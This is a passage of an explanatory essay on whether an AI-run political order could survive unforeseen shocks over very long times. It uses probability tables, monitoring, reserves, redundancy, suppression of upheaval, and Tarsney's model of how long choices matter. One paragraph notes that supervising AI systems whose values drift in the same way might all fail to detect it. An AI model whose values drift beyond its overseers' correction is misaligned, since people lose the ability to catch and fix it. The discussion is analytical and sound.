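| 100,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 10 million years | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an order could face a fatal surprise only about once in 10 million years.

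An order can reduce this rate by foreseeing more shocks or by surviving more of those it fails to foresee:

rate of fatal surprises = rate of dangerous shocks × share unforeseen × share of those that prove fatal

The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that dangerous shocks come once in 50 years and that the order averts every shock it foresees, which overstates the benefit of foresight.

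| | Shocks foreseen | Unforeseen shocks survived | Average time between fatal surprises | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 1,000 years | 0.005% |
| Better foresight | 90% | 90% | 5,000 years | 14% |
| Better survival | 50% | 99.9% | 100,000 years | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 99.9% | 500,000 years | 98% |

Halving the share of shocks that the order fails to foresee helps exactly as much as halving the share of unforeseen shocks that prove fatal. But foresight probably has less room to improve. If a tenth of dangerous shocks have no early signs, no forecaster can do better than the 90% in the table. Lasting thousands of years would therefore depend more on surviving unforeseen shocks than on foreseeing more of them. The order's ability to survive them is also limited, and nobody knows whether it could survive 99.9% of them.

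An AI-run political order also couldn't learn from its own history how safe it was. Its planners would need about 3,000 years without a fatal surprise before they could rule out, with 95% confidence, that such surprises happen more than once every 1,000 years on average.

### What could replace foresight?

A thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by measuring and correcting the temperature. Similarly, an order that constantly monitored itself would need to see only as far ahead as its corrections take to work. If a problem doubles in size every month and monitors detect it at 1% of its fatal size, the order has between six and seven months to stop it. If the problem doubles every day, the order has less than a week. The warning it needs depends on how fast problems grow, not on how long the order is meant to last, so six months of foresight could be enough for an order that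 lasts a million years.

The monitoring would have to be continuous. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new uncertainties grew. Monitoring also gives little protection against sudden harm, such as a surprise attack, or against a fault the monitors share. If the values of all the supervising AI systems drifted in the same direction, they might all fail to detect it.

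Consulting an unchanged copy of the original AI is meant to solve this. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But the copy would first have to learn about a world that might be unrecognizable to it, and its judgment might depend on who explained that world. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting several copies, briefing them in different ways and letting them discuss the answer.

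Planners can build reserves without knowing when a shock will come, but they need some idea of how severe shocks can be and how often they happen. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an AI civilisation could store enough energy to survive several years without sunlight. A reserve is less useful if shocks come close together. If they come once a century on average and the reserve takes 20 years to refill, there is an 18% chance that the next shock will arrive before it is full.

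Spare copies are another kind of reserve. Suppose an order keeps its essential systems at five sites, and a shock has an independent 10% chance of destroying each one. The chance of losing all five is then 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a flaw common to every site lets the shock destroy them all, the chance of losing everything rises to about 1%, and adding more sites hardly reduces it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that large failures may not be independent. Their main uncertainty about threats from inside the order is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is highly centralised.

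Planners could also choose policies that work tolerably well in many possible futures. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's article suggested asking an AI for plans that do not rely on predicting the unpredictable. For example, an electricity grid with several sources of power can keep running if any one of them fails, whatever the cause. Such plans usually cost more than a plan designed for the most likely future, and they may still fail in a future unlike any the planners considered.

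Some proposed uses of AI would make a political order less able to cope with surprises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that AI could let countries make commitments they can never revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliation also hurts them. The promise may deter attackers because nobody can cancel it, but that also means nobody could stop the retaliation if a false alarm of an unforeseen kind triggered it.

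### Could an order make its own world predictable?

A political order might see further ahead by preventing events that are hard to forecast. In the earlier example of patterns that break at a rate of 2% a year, a forecast that a pattern will continue is at least 90% likely to be right up to about five years ahead. If the order prevents three quarters of the breaks, that limit rises to 21 years, even though its forecasters are no better than before.

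There is reason to expect an AI-run order to try to reduce chaos. AI Impacts argues that any intelligent planner has an incentive to do so, because planning is easier in a predictable world. It compares this to the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones, though Scott's book is about how such schemes failed.

MacAskill argues that competition between countries and new inventions have caused much of the upheaval in history. The competition could end if one power became dominant or if weapons made defence much easier than attack. Inventions would stop causing upheaval once society had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, a condition he calls technological maturity.

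Values might also become easier to predict without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used mathematical models and simulations to study how norms change in a population that often uses AI. They warn that values may become locked in if the systems do not adapt as people's values change.

To become much more predictable, a political order would have to remove several causes of upheaval together, because removing one may achieve little if others remain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

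An AI-run order would also have to get through the period before technological maturity. MacAskill expects AI to compress many major discoveries into a few years or decades, so the order might face its least predictable period when its defences were newest. It could halt research instead, but then it might lack technologies it needed later. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that stops progress too early and so can't leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

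Suppressing rivals and critics can also remove useful warnings. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were visibly "richer and happier". A ruler might see that comparison as a threat to stability, but it was also evidence that Soviet policies were failing. MacAskill points out that a global dictator would never need to hear an opposing view. Such a ruler might therefore face fewer sudden changes but discover serious mistakes later.

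A single world government also concentrates the risk of collapse. Imagine 200 countries, each with an independent 1% chance of collapse every year. About two will collapse in a typical year, and the chance that all 200 collapse together is negligible. If one government with the same 1% risk replaces them, most years will pass without a collapse, but the first one will affect everyone. The world would look more stable for decades, although the average share of humanity living through a collapse each year would still be 1%. A world government could be much safer than the countries it replaced, but it would have to be extremely safe to make a global collapse as unlikely as it was before.

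Some sources of surprise are beyond any government's control. Engineers can keep a solid object on a track, but AI Impacts notes that they cannot fully constrain the motion of a fluid. The weather and storms on the Sun would therefore remain partly unpredictable. The arrival of an alien civilisation would too, and Finnveden and colleagues consider this the most likely threat to an order that had otherwise secured its future, though they do not expect it for at least several million years. Flaws in the order's own AI systems seem a more immediate danger, because the order can't suppress flaws it doesn't know about.

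### How long do the effects of a choice last?

The founders of an order would also want to know how long their choices would matter. Tarsney models a choice that makes some lasting state of the world more likely, such as having a certain constitution. The choice makes a difference until an event occurs that would leave the world in the same state whatever the founders had chosen. For example, a conqueror might abolish the constitution they established, or a later movement might have introduced it even if they had failed to.

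If such events happen at random at a yearly rate r, the chance that the choice still matters after t years is e^(−rt). In the simplest version of the model, the choice is equally valuable in every year that it matters, so the share of its expected long-run effect that falls within the first t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

| Average time until an event cancels the choice | Half of the effect is over by | 99% of the effect is over by |
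|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 69 years | 461 years |
| 1,000 years | 693 years | 4,605 years |
| 10,000 years | 6,931 years | 46,052 years |

In Tarsney's model, the far future begins 1,000 years from now, and beyond that point we can predict some general trends but not particular events. Evidence from forecasting suggests that for politics, this point is usually decades away, not centuries.

An effect can also last without being important or reliably good. Tarsney's example is a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground. We can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but it will make no difference to anyone. More seriously, civilisation might survive but drift unpredictably between good and bad institutions. Someone who helped it survive would then have had a lasting effect, but could not know whether it would be good.

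Tarsney suspects that later events would cancel the effects of political reforms sooner than those of efforts to prevent human extinction, because later generations can repeal a reform or might have introduced it anyway. Those who argue that AI could lock in a political order are in effect claiming that it could make such events much rarer. MacAskill adds that the effects of a choice can outlast the government that made it. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change completely, but the distant future could still depend on which country had won.

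Nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, and this uncertainty affects the answer in the same way as uncertainty about the yearly risk of war. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000 years. The chance that a choice still matters after 10,000 years is then about 45%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give 0.6%. Predictions about such distant effects therefore depend mainly on how likely one thinks the lower rate is, and no historical record is long enough to settle that.
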